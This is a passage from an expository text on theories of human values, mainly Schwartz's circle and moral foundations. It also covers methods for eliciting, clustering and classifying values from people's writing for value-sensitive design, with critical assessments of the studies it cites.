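| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Interest in novelty and mastery (shared with self-direction, which closes the circle) |

Tradition and conformity occupy the same slice of the circle, with tradition further out, because both put social expectations before the self.

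Values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle conflict. Self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition, which Schwartz calls openness to change versus conservation. Power and achievement oppose universalism and benevolence, which he calls self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Opposing values conflict in practice because someone busy pursuing their own success has less time for people who need help, and someone who accepts inherited customs will try fewer new things.

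Neighbouring values can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, explains that benevolence and conformity both promote cooperation, but people cooperate out of conformity to avoid bad consequences for themselves. uHelp's records could not distinguish these two motives, just as they could not distinguish a volunteer's liking for dogs from a value.

The values blend into one another, so the boundaries between them are a matter of convenience. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. It splits universalism into concern for all people, concern for nature, and tolerance, and splits five other values in two: self-direction (thought and action), power (dominance and resources), security (personal and societal), conformity (rules and interpersonal) and benevolence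 (caring and dependability). It also adds humility and face (protecting one's public image), and leaves stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition undivided.

Dividing values into narrower ones can matter a good deal. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security were much more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while valuing personal security didn't predict this view at all. A researcher who measured security with a single score could easily have concluded that these people feared for their own safety.

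### How importance ratings produce a circle

Schwartz tested his circular model of values by asking respondents to rate 56 specific values, such as "wealth" and "forgiving", as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

The analysis then correlates the ratings of every pair of values across respondents, which gives 1,540 correlations. Software places the values as points on a flat map so that, as far as possible, pairs with higher correlations are closer together. If "an exciting life" correlates at 0.6 with "a varied life", at 0.1 with "honest" and at −0.3 with "respect for tradition", then "a varied life" should be the closest of the three to "an exciting life" and "respect for tradition" the furthest away. The software uses only the order of the correlations, not their size. No flat map can preserve the order of all 1,540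 pairs, so the software searches for the arrangement that violates it least.

Finally, the researchers divide the map into regions. Schwartz accepted a region as evidence for one of the ten values if at least 70% of the points in it were items he had assigned to that value in advance. If the theory is right, the regions should look like slices of a pie, in the predicted order.

The software has no information about which items belong together, so a good match with the theory is evidence for it. But the people who draw the lines know the expected groupings, and they have some freedom because the lines may bend. In the 2012 study, the software even started from the theorised circle, although Schwartz and colleagues report very similar results from another starting layout.

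Distance on the map shows how priorities go together across people, but it doesn't show that anyone feels torn between two values. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience the conflicts between opposite sides of the circle, and the correlations fit that explanation. They would also fit if some families taught children both obedience and tradition and discouraged thrill-seeking, while others did the reverse. A designer should therefore be careful about treating opposite values as trade-offs in a particular case. For example, a village festival can serve both tradition and stimulation.

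### What the cross-cultural evidence supports

Schwartz's 1994 test covered 25,863 respondents in 97 samples from 44 countries. The opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 samples, and that between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94.

The ten separate values had less support. All ten formed distinct regions in only 29% of samples, and the most common result was eight distinct regions with the other two values mixed together. Schwartz replies that a continuum should produce some mixing between neighbours. This is fair, though it makes the theory harder to refute. He also counted the swaps of adjacent values needed to turn each observed order into the predicted one. Ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7. In all but one sample, the order was closer to the prediction than chance would explain.

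Later tests of the 19 values show a similar pattern. In the 2012 study, benevolence and universalism appeared in reverse order in all 15 samples, but the four broad groups appeared as predicted in every sample. *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) reports that an analysis across 49 cultural groups reproduced the theorised order of all 19. However, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) pooled 318 studies, sorted the countries into eight clusters, and found that two did not fit the circle. The two broad oppositions are the most reliable part of the theory, and the theorised order of the values is a good approximation.

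People whose values share the same structure can still have different priorities. For example, two people can agree that tradition and stimulation conflict but disagree about which matters more. Even so, average priorities are surprisingly similar across nations. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, then repeated the comparison with teachers in 56 nations and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest almost everywhere, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In 83% of samples, the group's ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the worldwide average.

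These averages hide most of the disagreement about values, which Fischer and Schwartz found is between individuals in the same country. Nearly everyone puts benevolence first, so a designer learns little from finding that uHelp's members do too, and more from where their ranking differs from the usual order.

The evidence that the ten values are complete is the weakest. Local researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought the survey lacked, and Schwartz and Bardi report that these all correlated with existing types as expected. But the slices cover the whole map, so any single added value must fall in one of them. A missing type could show up only if several added values formed a region of their own. Something like this happened once, when four values related to good citizenship formed a separate region among Polish teachers, but among Polish students they fell inside security.

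Schwartz also points out that the maps have no large empty areas, but gaps appear when he deletes a whole group of values. This suggests that no big part of the circle is missing, though values that have little to do with either of the two oppositions could still be missing. Schwartz accepts that completeness cannot be tested definitively. Privacy, for example, is not among the 56 items in the 1994 survey.

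### Lists for moral judgement and for countries

Moral foundations theory is narrower than Schwartz's theory because it covers only what people judge to be right and wrong. It leaves out ambition and pleasure, for example, because people don't usually think it wrong to lack them. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph began the theory in 2004 by searching work in anthropology, psychology and primatology for moral concerns that recur across cultures and could plausibly have evolved. The best-known version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

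Its creators have always treated the list as open to revision. They later proposed liberty as a sixth foundation, to cover resentment of domination. After surveys in 25 populations, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute. This split would have helped the developers of uHelp, because the single mothers' idea of fairness is close to proportionality and the other community's is closer to equality.

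Schwartz's items also separate the two versions, but in a different way. "Reciprocation of favours", which the survey explains as avoiding indebtedness, usually falls under security, while "equality" falls under universalism.

Other lists describe countries. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart distinguished materialist values, which emphasise economic and physical security, from post-materialist values, which emphasise self-expression and quality of life. He and Christian Welzel later used the World Values Survey to place countries on two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and is based on questions about God, obedience, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and is based on questions about priorities for society, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust.

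Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, analysed questionnaires that IBM gave its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. He found four dimensions on which country averages differed: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity (roughly, competition versus care and modesty), and uncertainty avoidance. He later added long-term orientation and indulgence versus restraint.

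These dimensions describe how national averages vary together, and the same pattern need not hold among individuals. Countries where many people sign petitions may also have many happy people, but within each country the people who sign could be the unhappy ones. This is another reason not to give a Dutch user a value profile based on Dutch averages.

### One lockdown rule under two lists

Suppose a town bans all visits to its care homes during a pandemic, and residents give the reasons below for and against the ban. Here is one reasonable way to sort these reasons under Schwartz's ten values and the 2023 version of moral foundations.

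| Reason | Schwartz | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|
| "Visitors could bring in the virus and kill people." | Security | Care |
| "My mother is dying alone." | Benevolence | Care |
| "I can decide for myself what risks to take." | Self-direction | None |
| "The rules apply until someone changes them." | Conformity | Authority |
| "Staff go in and out, so why can't families?" | Universalism | Equality |

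On Schwartz's list, the ban most visibly sets self-direction against security and conformity. A designer who relied on the circle would expect support for the ban to be strongest among people who prize security and conformity. Some disputes do follow the circle. Schwartz reports in his overview that, among more than 35,000 Europeans, those who valued tradition and conformity were less likely to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish, while those who valued universalism and hedonism were more likely to. If the care home dispute followed the circle too, the obvious compromise would be a looser or shorter ban.

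In moral foundations theory, the first two reasons both come from care. The daughter and the people who want to keep her out share a value but disagree about what it requires. This suggests a different solution, such as letting her in after a test and in protective clothing, which could satisfy both sides without trading freedom against safety. But the list doesn't cover the third reason, so anyone who objects to being told what to do will seem to have no moral reason unless the designer adds liberty.

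Schwartz's list doesn't capture health well. Its survey counts the item "healthy" towards security, but in 45% of 255 samples the item fell far from the security values. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies across cultures. Rokeach's 1973 list would work less well for a lockdown, because it doesn't mention health. Braithwaite and Law identified two gaps in that list, physical well-being and individual rights, and a lockdown restricts the second to protect the first.

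### Whether to start from a general list

The clearest reason to use a general list is that it lets researchers compare communities. If one community's list contains "landscape preservation" and another's contains "balanced give and take", nobody can tell from the lists which community cares more about security. Schwartz's ten values allow that comparison, and also let researchers compare both communities with the worldwide average. Researchers have already tested these values for decades, and Schwartz's newest questionnaire exists in 45 language versions.

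A general list also prompts designers to ask about things that nobody mentions. People at a uHelp meeting may talk about fairness without anyone admitting that they would be ashamed to be seen asking for help. A designer who works through the 19 values will reach "face" and think to ask about that shame.

Critics object that experts make these lists, so the categories may not be the members' own. Schwartz let local collaborators add values, but they were researchers too. The labels are also abstract. Everyone at the meeting could agree on universalism and still not know whether the app should match requests to offers, which is why Liscio and colleagues prefer context-specific values. A designer can partly answer these objections by using the general values as broad headings and putting the specific ones underneath.

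The lists' apparent fixedness is less of a problem. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, writes that researchers can divide his circle of values into as many or as few values as they find useful, and can reword the instructions to ask about one setting, such as work. However, dividing the circle more finely only helps with values already on it.

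The charge of cultural bias is harder to answer. Teachers and students made up 83 of the 97 samples in the 1994 test, all of them from literate societies, and the circle fitted Western samples somewhat better than those from the Far East and South America. The method itself also tends to discard values distinctive to particular communities. Schwartz considered an eleventh value, spirituality, but dropped it because it formed its own region in only 42% of samples. That is sensible for a list meant to hold everywhere, but a designer working with a monastery, or with a hospice run by a religious order, would want spirituality included.

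It seems better to collect community members' own words first, then check a general list for values they left out. People who see the list first are likely to fit what they care about into its categories. If the main purpose is to compare many communities, though, there is little choice but to start with the list.

### Adapting Schwartz to AI

Schwartz's theory predates most of the systems that designers now want to align with people's values, and two groups of researchers have tried to adapt it. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed 411 papers on alignment, extracted the values each one studied, and sorted them under Schwartz's ten. Some values did not fit, so the researchers added a group called "Desired Values for AI Tools", which is divided into usability (accessibility, adaptability and cost) and human-likeness (transparency, autonomy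 and awareness). The resulting taxonomy has 69 example values. They also found that the papers had neglected some of Schwartz's values, including loyalty and protecting the environment.

This is useful as a map of what researchers have studied, but it's rather uneven as a list of values. The entry for stimulation includes both "a varied life" and "diversity", which in this research can mean that a model gives varied outputs. The list puts robustness under achievement, although a system's ability to withstand errors is unlike a person's desire to succeed. It also treats transparency as a kind of human-likeness, which is odd because people are poor at explaining their own decisions.

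These misfits arise because Schwartz treats a value as a guiding principle in someone's life, whereas many of the added entries are qualities that people want in a tool. Usability matters to a uHelp member mostly because it lets her get or give help, so a designer who weighs usability against benevolence is comparing a means with an end.

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, define values as properties that are desirable for a given kind of thing, here algorithmic systems. They take their values from AI ethics documents and arrange them in a circle with two oppositions, a layout borrowed from Schwartz. The first opposition is between privacy, security and performance (conservation) and transparency and explainability (openness). The second is between fairness and respect for the public interest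 (universalism) and values that let people contest a decision and keep humans involved (individual empowerment).

Their running example is a system that accepts or refuses life insurance applications, using data that include the applicant's family medical history. The circle would show the system's developers that privacy and explainability might clash. If the system refuses a man because of his sister's illness, a full explanation would reveal her diagnosis to him.

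The second opposition is less convincing. An applicant who contests a refusal may expose an error that affects everyone like him, so contesting decisions can help make a system fair. Yurrita and colleagues placed the values on their circle by reasoning from the documents, whereas Schwartz derived his from importance ratings. Conflicts between a system's properties also depend on its design, and changing the design can remove them. Their circle is useful as a list of tensions to check for in each system, but it lacks the kind of evidence that supports Schwartz's.

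## Finding and sorting values in what people write

Designers can often use what a community's members have already written, such as consultation answers, forum posts, complaints and messages to one another. Researchers use such text in two ways. Some infer the values behind the text and list them. Others start with a list, such as Schwartz's ten values, and sort the text into it. Sorting is easier to automate, but it can't identify values missing from the list. For example, even if many residents write about the view across the fields, sorting their text into Schwartz's ten values won't identify landscape as a value.

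### Axies, step by step

Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) describe *Axies*, a method named after the Greek word for values. A small group of annotators reads opinions that people have written about one subject and lists the values behind them. In the tests, the opinions came from Participatory Value Evaluation, a form of consultation in which citizens choose among policy options and can explain their choices. One person who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again called loneliness and isolation "a bigger killer than Corona".

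Nobody can read tens of thousands of these, so software chooses which ones the annotators see. It first uses a language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each opinion into a vector of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Each value that an annotator writes down also gets a vector, the sum of the vectors for its name and keywords, scaled to length one. For every unread opinion *o*, the software then finds the nearest thing already covered:

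*d*(*o*) = min over *s* of [1 − cos(*o*, *s*)]

Here *s* stands for each opinion that anyone in the group has seen and each value that this annotator has added. The software shows the annotator the opinion with the largest *d*, which is the one least like anything covered so far.

Suppose an annotator has read an opinion about loneliness and added the value "mental health". Of the three opinions that remain, one about a father who sits alone all day is 0.2 from that value, one about students missing their exams is 0.6 away, and one about shops going bankrupt is 0.7 away. She reads the one about shops next because it is the farthest, and adds "economic prosperity". If the opinion about exams is 0.5 from this new value, its distance to the nearest value drops to 0.5. That is still farther than the opinion about the father, so she reads about the exams next. She may never read the opinion about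 the father, but "mental health" already covers it.

Each annotator works alone at this stage. After reading each opinion, she can add a value, change an existing one or move on. The software suggests five related keywords for any new value name. She can also ask for opinions close to a value that she finds hard to define. She stops when she has read many opinions in a row without making any changes.

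The group then combines its members' lists and compares the values in pairs, starting with the two whose vectors are most similar. The person who wrote each value explains it, calling up the opinions that prompted it if necessary. The group merges the two values if they are the same, rewords them if they differ but the difference is unclear, and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

Finally, the annotators check each entry against Schwartz's criteria for a value, except the requirement that a value apply across situations. They also write a defining goal for each value, stating what someone who holds it wants in this setting. For "mental health", the goal is to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being.

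One weakness is that the vectors measure how similar two texts are, and similar texts can express different values. For example, "My mother is dying alone" and "visitors will bring the virus in" are both about visits to care homes. If the software places them close together, an annotator who has read one may not see the other for a long time.

### Testing the lists

Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) tested Axies with 80 people in *What values should an agent align with?* Six of them, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who already worked on values, made the lists of values in two groups of three. Both groups worked on 59,461 Dutch opinions about relaxing Covid-19 restrictions and 3,221 about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân. The opinions were machine-translated into English because some of the annotators didn't read Dutch well. Each list took each annotator about three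 hours.

Two "policy experts", graduate students with a background in technology and policy, then rated all the values together with Schwartz's ten, without knowing which list each value came from. They judged how much knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policymaker. For Covid policy, they rated the Covid values well above the energy values and Schwartz's, and for energy policy they rated the energy values well above the other two sets.

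Their ratings of individual values are less dependable. "Control", from one of the Covid lists, averaged below 3 out of 5 for Covid policy but above 3 for energy. The same two people had done a similar exercise for the 2021 paper, in which "care" and "representation" scored below 3 for their own subject. In 2022, the values that did so were "control", "representation", "technological innovation" and "equal opportunities".

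The remaining 72 participants were online crowd workers. Each used one list to label a sample of opinions, and three workers labelled each opinion with each list. The workers applied the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about which opinions to apply them to. But agreement was low for every list. With Schwartz's list it was poor on average, and only two of the ten values reached a "fair" level.

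Schwartz's values did better on clarity, and workers found them about as clear as the Covid values and clearer than the energy values. The least clear value was "distrust", which one group had defined as the view that government and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf. Liscio and colleagues suspect people couldn't connect the name with the definition.

These results favour context-specific lists for work within one setting, but some of the advantage was built in. The annotators wrote each list from the same body of opinions that the workers later labelled, so it ought to fit better than a list designed for the whole of human life. (The length of the lists can't explain the Covid result, since the two Covid lists had eleven and nine values and Schwartz's has ten.)

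A designer who uses general values as headings for local ones may not need every general value. In the energy opinions, Schwartz's universalism and self-direction each overlapped with several Axies values. Stimulation and tradition overlapped with almost none, so a designer could leave them out of an energy survey.

The tests don't show that the software helped, because Liscio and colleagues never compared Axies with the same procedure without its AI component. In *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah leave a comparison with a fully manual method to future work. Three people who spent 70 minutes reading randomly chosen opinions might have produced much the same list. Showing the most unusual opinions first could even waste time, because jokes and bad translations are also unusual.

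The Dutch citizens who wrote the opinions never checked the lists either. The annotators chose the names, and crowd workers rated how clear they were. Most of these workers were from Europe, but they were not chosen from the people consulted. The annotators were all highly educated and aged between 20 and 35, which matters because the opinions were about whether to let visitors into nursing homes.

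### When two values count as the same

Two groups worked separately on the same opinions, so comparing their lists shows how much a list depends on who makes it. Here are the two Covid lists, matched by name and by the definitions Liscio and colleagues give.

| Group 1 | Group 2 | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Same name |
| Enjoyment | Pleasure | Near-synonyms |
| Economic prosperity | Economic security | Different names, probably one value |
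| Safety | Safety and health | Group 2's is wider |
| Well-being | Mental health | Group 1's is wider |
| Being social, nuclear family | Belonging to a group | Two values against one |
| Fairness | Equality | Related, but they can conflict |
| Feasibility, care, control | Conformity, acceptance of misbehaviour | No obvious partner |

Names are a poor guide to whether two values are the same. Group 1 defined "economic prosperity" as "being able to pay and afford what you need", which would suit group 2's "economic security" at least as well. "Fairness" and "equality" sound similar but can lead people to different choices. One option in the consultation was to lift all restrictions for people who were immune. Someone who thinks it unfair to restrict people who pose no danger would support it, while someone who wants the same rules for everybody would not. A system that merged the two values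 would not record that disagreement.

Liscio and colleagues used the crowd workers' labels instead. For each pair of values, they divided the number of opinions labelled with both by the number labelled with at least one. If workers labelled 20 opinions "fairness" and 15 "equality", and 7 of these had both labels, the overlap is 7 / (20 + 15 − 7) = 0.25. The researchers found that every value overlapped to some degree with at least one value on the other group's list, and concluded that no value belonged to one list alone.

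That is a very low bar, because a single shared opinion is enough for two values to count as associated. In the example, one shared opinion would give an overlap of 1/34, or about 0.03. Overlap also can't distinguish values that mean the same thing from values that people tend to mention together. Someone who writes about a bankrupt café may well mention the owner's stress, but money and mental health are different values.

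It seems safer to call two values the same only if the members who hold one would accept the other's definition in its place, and no available choice would satisfy one but violate the other. By that test, the two groups agreed on perhaps half of their Covid values. The two lists are better evidence that Axies identifies the same broad concerns each time than that it divides them into values the same way.

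"Feasibility" raises a different problem, since probably nobody holds it as a value. People want a feasible policy because they want whatever the policy is for. The energy lists contain similar entries, such as "inevitability" and "organizational leadership". These may be reasons people gave that the annotators recorded as values.

### Letting software name the values

Axies leaves naming the values to people. Other researchers have used software for more of this work, partly because earlier research suggested that free text contains things questionnaires miss. According to Liscio and colleagues, Boyd and colleagues (2015) found that values drawn from people's free writing, such as Facebook updates, predicted more of their real-world behaviour than values from questionnaires such as Schwartz's. Wilson and colleagues built on this with an algorithm that uses many small judgements from crowd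 workers to arrange values in a hierarchy, but they wanted a general list rather than one for a particular setting.

The Boyd result is a good reason to read what people write, but it doesn't show that writing is closer to their values. Habits and circumstances also affect what people write, and they predict behaviour very well. For example, someone who posts every day about her commute will probably commute tomorrow.

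In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) automate almost every step. They took 5,728 two-option dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had the language model GPT-4o name the core value behind each option in one to four words. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, the model gave "fulfillment" and "stability".

This produced 2,288 different values. The software turned them into vectors, grouped nearby vectors into clusters, and had GPT-4o name each cluster. It then grouped the clusters into broader ones, and grouped those again. For example, "perseverance in love" went into "loyalty in relationship", then into "commitment", and finally into "benevolence and connection".

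The researchers chose the number of levels and the number of clusters at the top, then set the numbers in between with a formula that shrinks the list by the same factor at each step. Going from 2,288 values to 4 in three steps requires a factor of (4/2,288)^(1/3), or about 0.12, which gives roughly 276, 33 and 4 clusters. The published hierarchy has 175, 33 and 4, presumably because the researchers also merged clusters with near-identical names.

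The four top values are exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. Chen and colleagues note that these match the four broad groups in Schwartz's theory. The match is weak evidence that people's dilemmas produce Schwartz's scheme unprompted, because the researchers asked for four clusters. The names also came from a model whose training data surely included a great deal about Schwartz, and three of them use his words.

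Two of the researchers checked 800 of the extracted values against the dilemmas, and both accepted 92% of them. This shows that the values were plausible but not that they were the best ones, because a reader who sees "stability" with a justification attached may accept it and would have accepted "family" too. The two researchers also sorted 458 of the small values into the four top ones. Where they agreed, the software's hierarchy matched their choice 96.7% of the time. Neither check covers the middle levels, where most decisions about which values to merge are made.

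The method also allows only one value per option, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. People may stay in a small town for stability, for their parents and for the price of houses. The value behind an option also may not be one the writer holds, since she may have listed staying only because her mother keeps arguing for it.

Even so, clustering is an easy way to see which values are involved in different settings. The most common conflict was between stability and growth on the career forum, and between security and connection on the friendship forum. A designer could give a group of members the 33 middle-level values as a first draft and let them remove, split or rename values.

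### Sorting text into a list that already exists

A value classifier is a program that predicts which values from a fixed list a text expresses. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. The main public tests have been the ValueEval shared tasks, competitions in which teams build systems for the same data.

*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes 9,324 arguments collected for the 2023 task from six kinds of source, including religious texts, newspaper editorials and online democracy platforms. Three crowd workers labelled each argument for 54 values. The competition used 20 broader categories, and 39 teams entered.

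The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the true labels that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that finds 40 of 100 arguments about equality, and is right half the time when it labels an argument "equality", has an F1 score of 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. In *SemEval-2023 Task 4*, Kiesel (2023) reports a best score of 0.87 for nature but only 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face and humility. Nature is probably easy to detect because people who care about it use words like "forest" and "climate", while people who are worried about losing face rarely say so.

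The 2024 task was harder because systems had to find values in long texts in eight languages and say whether the text described each value as attained or not, according to *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a page by Touché, the research lab that ran the task. Yunis (2024), in *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024*, gives two examples about relatives of people killed in the Troubles in Northern Ireland. A sentence about their campaign for justice counts as concern for others "attained", and one about justice that never came counts as the same value "constrained". The distinction matters to a designer because a community that constantly complains about unfairness cares about fairness at least as much as one that celebrates fairness.

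Scores on the 2024 data are still low. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested systems on single sentences from the English version, using Schwartz's 19 values and ignoring the difference between attained and constrained. The best system, a fairly small model trained on the task, had an average F1 of 0.314, with every value counting equally. At that score, roughly two-thirds of the system's labels for a typical value are wrong, and it misses roughly two-thirds of the true ones. The best large language model, given no training examples, scored 0.241. Yeste and Rosso tried three large models, all open and well behind the strongest models of 2026, and they call these scores a lower bound.

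Values are hard to identify partly because a sentence often doesn't contain the evidence needed. In one example, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to keep up its standard of living. The small model predicted benevolence from the sentence alone. The annotators' label was societal security, which the model predicted once it had the whole article and some notes on that value. But the same notes caused an error a little later, when a commissioner conceded that irregular arrivals had to be handled better. The right label was conformity to rules, and the model added societal security as well.

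Scores are much higher on a much easier test. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 20 language models to pick the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts from Schwartz's ten. The models were right 68.3% of the time on average, and the best model was right 85.9% of the time. Every text had exactly one correct answer, and the researchers had kept only texts on which two other models agreed. Individual human annotators chose the correct answer 78.1% of the time, less often than the best model, but the answer key had itself been written by models.

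Half of the errors in this test fell on a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle, about twice as many as the models' general labelling tendencies would explain. Many errors also went in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. Universalism was the correct label for 10% of the texts but made up only 5.8% of the models' answers.

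For a community profile, errors in one direction are worse than random ones, because collecting more text won't average them out. Suppose a town collects letters about a ban on care home visits, and many families ask why staff can go in and out when they can't. A classifier that tends to mistake demands for equal treatment for affection for relatives would mislabel many of these letters, and the council might offer sympathy and video calls without addressing the complaint about unequal treatment.

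One proposed improvement is to use Schwartz's circle to correct the labels. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) keep a trained classifier and change only how it chooses a set of values for a sentence. Each value gets a score for how far the classifier's confidence exceeds the usual threshold. The procedure adds up to 0.1 for each pair of close neighbours on the circle, subtracts 0.2 for each pair of opposites and 0.02 for each value after the first, and picks the set with the highest total. The resulting sets fit the circle better but are neither more nor less accurate.

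The correction can remove a correct label when a text really does express opposite values. Suppose a sentence about a village festival scores 0.15 for tradition and 0.10 for stimulation. Both labels would stand without the correction, but with it the pair scores 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.03, which is less than tradition alone, so the stimulation label is dropped. Yeste and Rosso intend the penalty to be mild, and a strong enough score overcomes it. But labels produced this way should not be used as evidence that a community's values follow Schwartz's circle.

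### Whether a text raises a question of value at all

About half of the sentences in the 2024 data carry no value label. A classifier that has to choose a value for every text will mislabel texts that express none, such as train timetables. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) come close to this in *Value Imprint*. They sorted 6,501 texts from a dataset used to train chatbots into seven values, compiled from philosophy journals and related work. The largest category, with 37% of the texts, was "information seeking". That describes what people use a chatbot for, and someone who asks how long to boil an egg is probably not expressing a value.

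The obvious remedy is to filter out such texts first. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, did this for Re³Culture, a dataset on the values of communities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They collected questions from chat logs and earlier datasets and had a language model sort them into four categories. The examples here are invented for uHelp.

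| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Too little context to tell | "Should I say yes?" |
| A | Facts or rules settle the answer | "When does the pharmacy close?" |
| B | The decision is made, and only the wording or method is open | "How do I politely turn down a request?" |
| C | Values or social norms decide the answer | "Do I owe help to someone who never helps?" |

Yao and colleagues kept only category C. Their classifier scored an F1 of 0.82 on this task, far above the scores for identifying particular values in news sentences, though the material was different. It may be easier to detect that a question depends on values than to identify which ones.

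Further filters removed questions that seemed unrealistic or unlikely to divide cultures. Participants from each community then chose from the remaining questions, answering only those they rated at least 4 for importance to their culture, for distinctiveness and for plausibility in real life. The communities differed in which situations they picked, so a designer can't assume that questions that reveal one community's values will reveal another's.

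Having members check the questions is a strength, but they could only reject questions, not restore ones the software had removed. One filter kept a question only if language models playing people from different cultures gave different answers. Yao and colleagues themselves found that such simulated answers vary less than real people's, so this filter may have dropped questions on which people disagree but models don't. Another filter required each question to be linked to Schwartz's values or to one of three other general frameworks, which reintroduces the gaps in those lists.

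A filter at the start also limits what later steps can find. If it lets through 80% of the sentences that express a value, even a perfect classifier will miss the other 20%. Yeste and Rosso report that such filters can make a system miss true cases in practice. A loose filter is better when the aim is to find out which values a community holds, because people can discard irrelevant texts later but will never see the ones the filter removed.

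### When readers disagree

All of these scores treat people's labels as correct, but people often label the same text differently. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, measured this disagreement. They had 1,079 Americans, who first had to complete a short training and pass a test, rate how strongly posts from X expressed Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. They collected 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts.

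For each post, the researchers compared how two people ranked the 19 values. The average correlation was 0.201, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone agreed that it strongly expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed widely about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can see of other people's lives.

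The figure overstates the disagreement, as Epstein and colleagues point out. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If two people each mark one value and choose different ones, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. If neither marks any values, the correlation is undefined and the case is excluded, even though they agree completely. Raters also saw the narrower values in a broad group only if they had first marked that group, so one early difference could produce several later ones.

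Other studies found much higher agreement, usually with fewer readers, more preparation or a simpler task. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models' stated values relate to their actions, included a check on human labelling. The measures below differ, so only the rough order of the results is meaningful.

| Study | Readers | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obi and colleagues | Five researchers, after several rounds of discussion | One of seven values | 0.85 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
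| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Two annotators | Whether each value is present | 0.75 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Twelve annotators with a guide, two per text | One of ten values | 0.58 (kappa) |
| Epstein and colleagues | 1,079 members of the public | Ratings for 19 values | 0.20 (rank correlation) |

Alpha and kappa correct for lucky guesses, much as cultural consensus analysis does. The Russian annotators chose the same value 62.4% of the time, which becomes 0.58 after the correction.

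Some disagreement between raters is surely error, which training can reduce. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, people agreed more with the average of the other raters (0.260) than with a single other rater, as one would expect if averaging cancels out mistakes. But discussion can also produce agreement by teaching everyone the same convention. Five researchers who decide to count a request for a recipe as "information seeking" will agree about recipes from then on, whether or not the convention is a good one.

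Some of the disagreement comes from overlapping definitions in the lists of values, so more careful reading would not remove it. In *Explainable Moral Values*, Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024) had a language model write sentences modelled on examples of particular moral values, then matched the sentences to formal definitions of those values. Only 30% of the sentences best matched the value that their examples illustrated, because the definitions shared so many elements.

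The best evidence that disagreement contains information is that it is partly predictable. Epstein and colleagues had each person answer 25 extra questions about posts that tend to divide people, then used the answers to adjust a model's predictions for that person on posts outside the training data. The model, trained on the most widely agreed ratings, correlated with individuals' ratings at 0.294 before the adjustment and 0.334 after it. Random mistakes can't be predicted from someone's other answers, so at least some of the differences between readers are stable. The gain is modest, however, and a stable difference might still come from consistently misunderstanding what "humility" means.

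Epstein and colleagues suggest a likely cause: people project their own values onto what they read. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how strongly people held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Projection is a problem for any method in which a few outsiders interpret a community's words. For example, six young researchers who care a lot about autonomy may find it in the opinions of people who were mostly worried about their shops.

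Whether to treat disagreement over labels as error depends on what the labels are for. A system that arranges a social media feed affects the people who read the posts. If half of them see humility in a post and half don't, the disagreement is a fact about the readers that a majority label would hide. With a consultation answer, however, the designer wants to know what its author cares about. The author usually has a view on that, and readers who attribute some other value to her are probably wrong.

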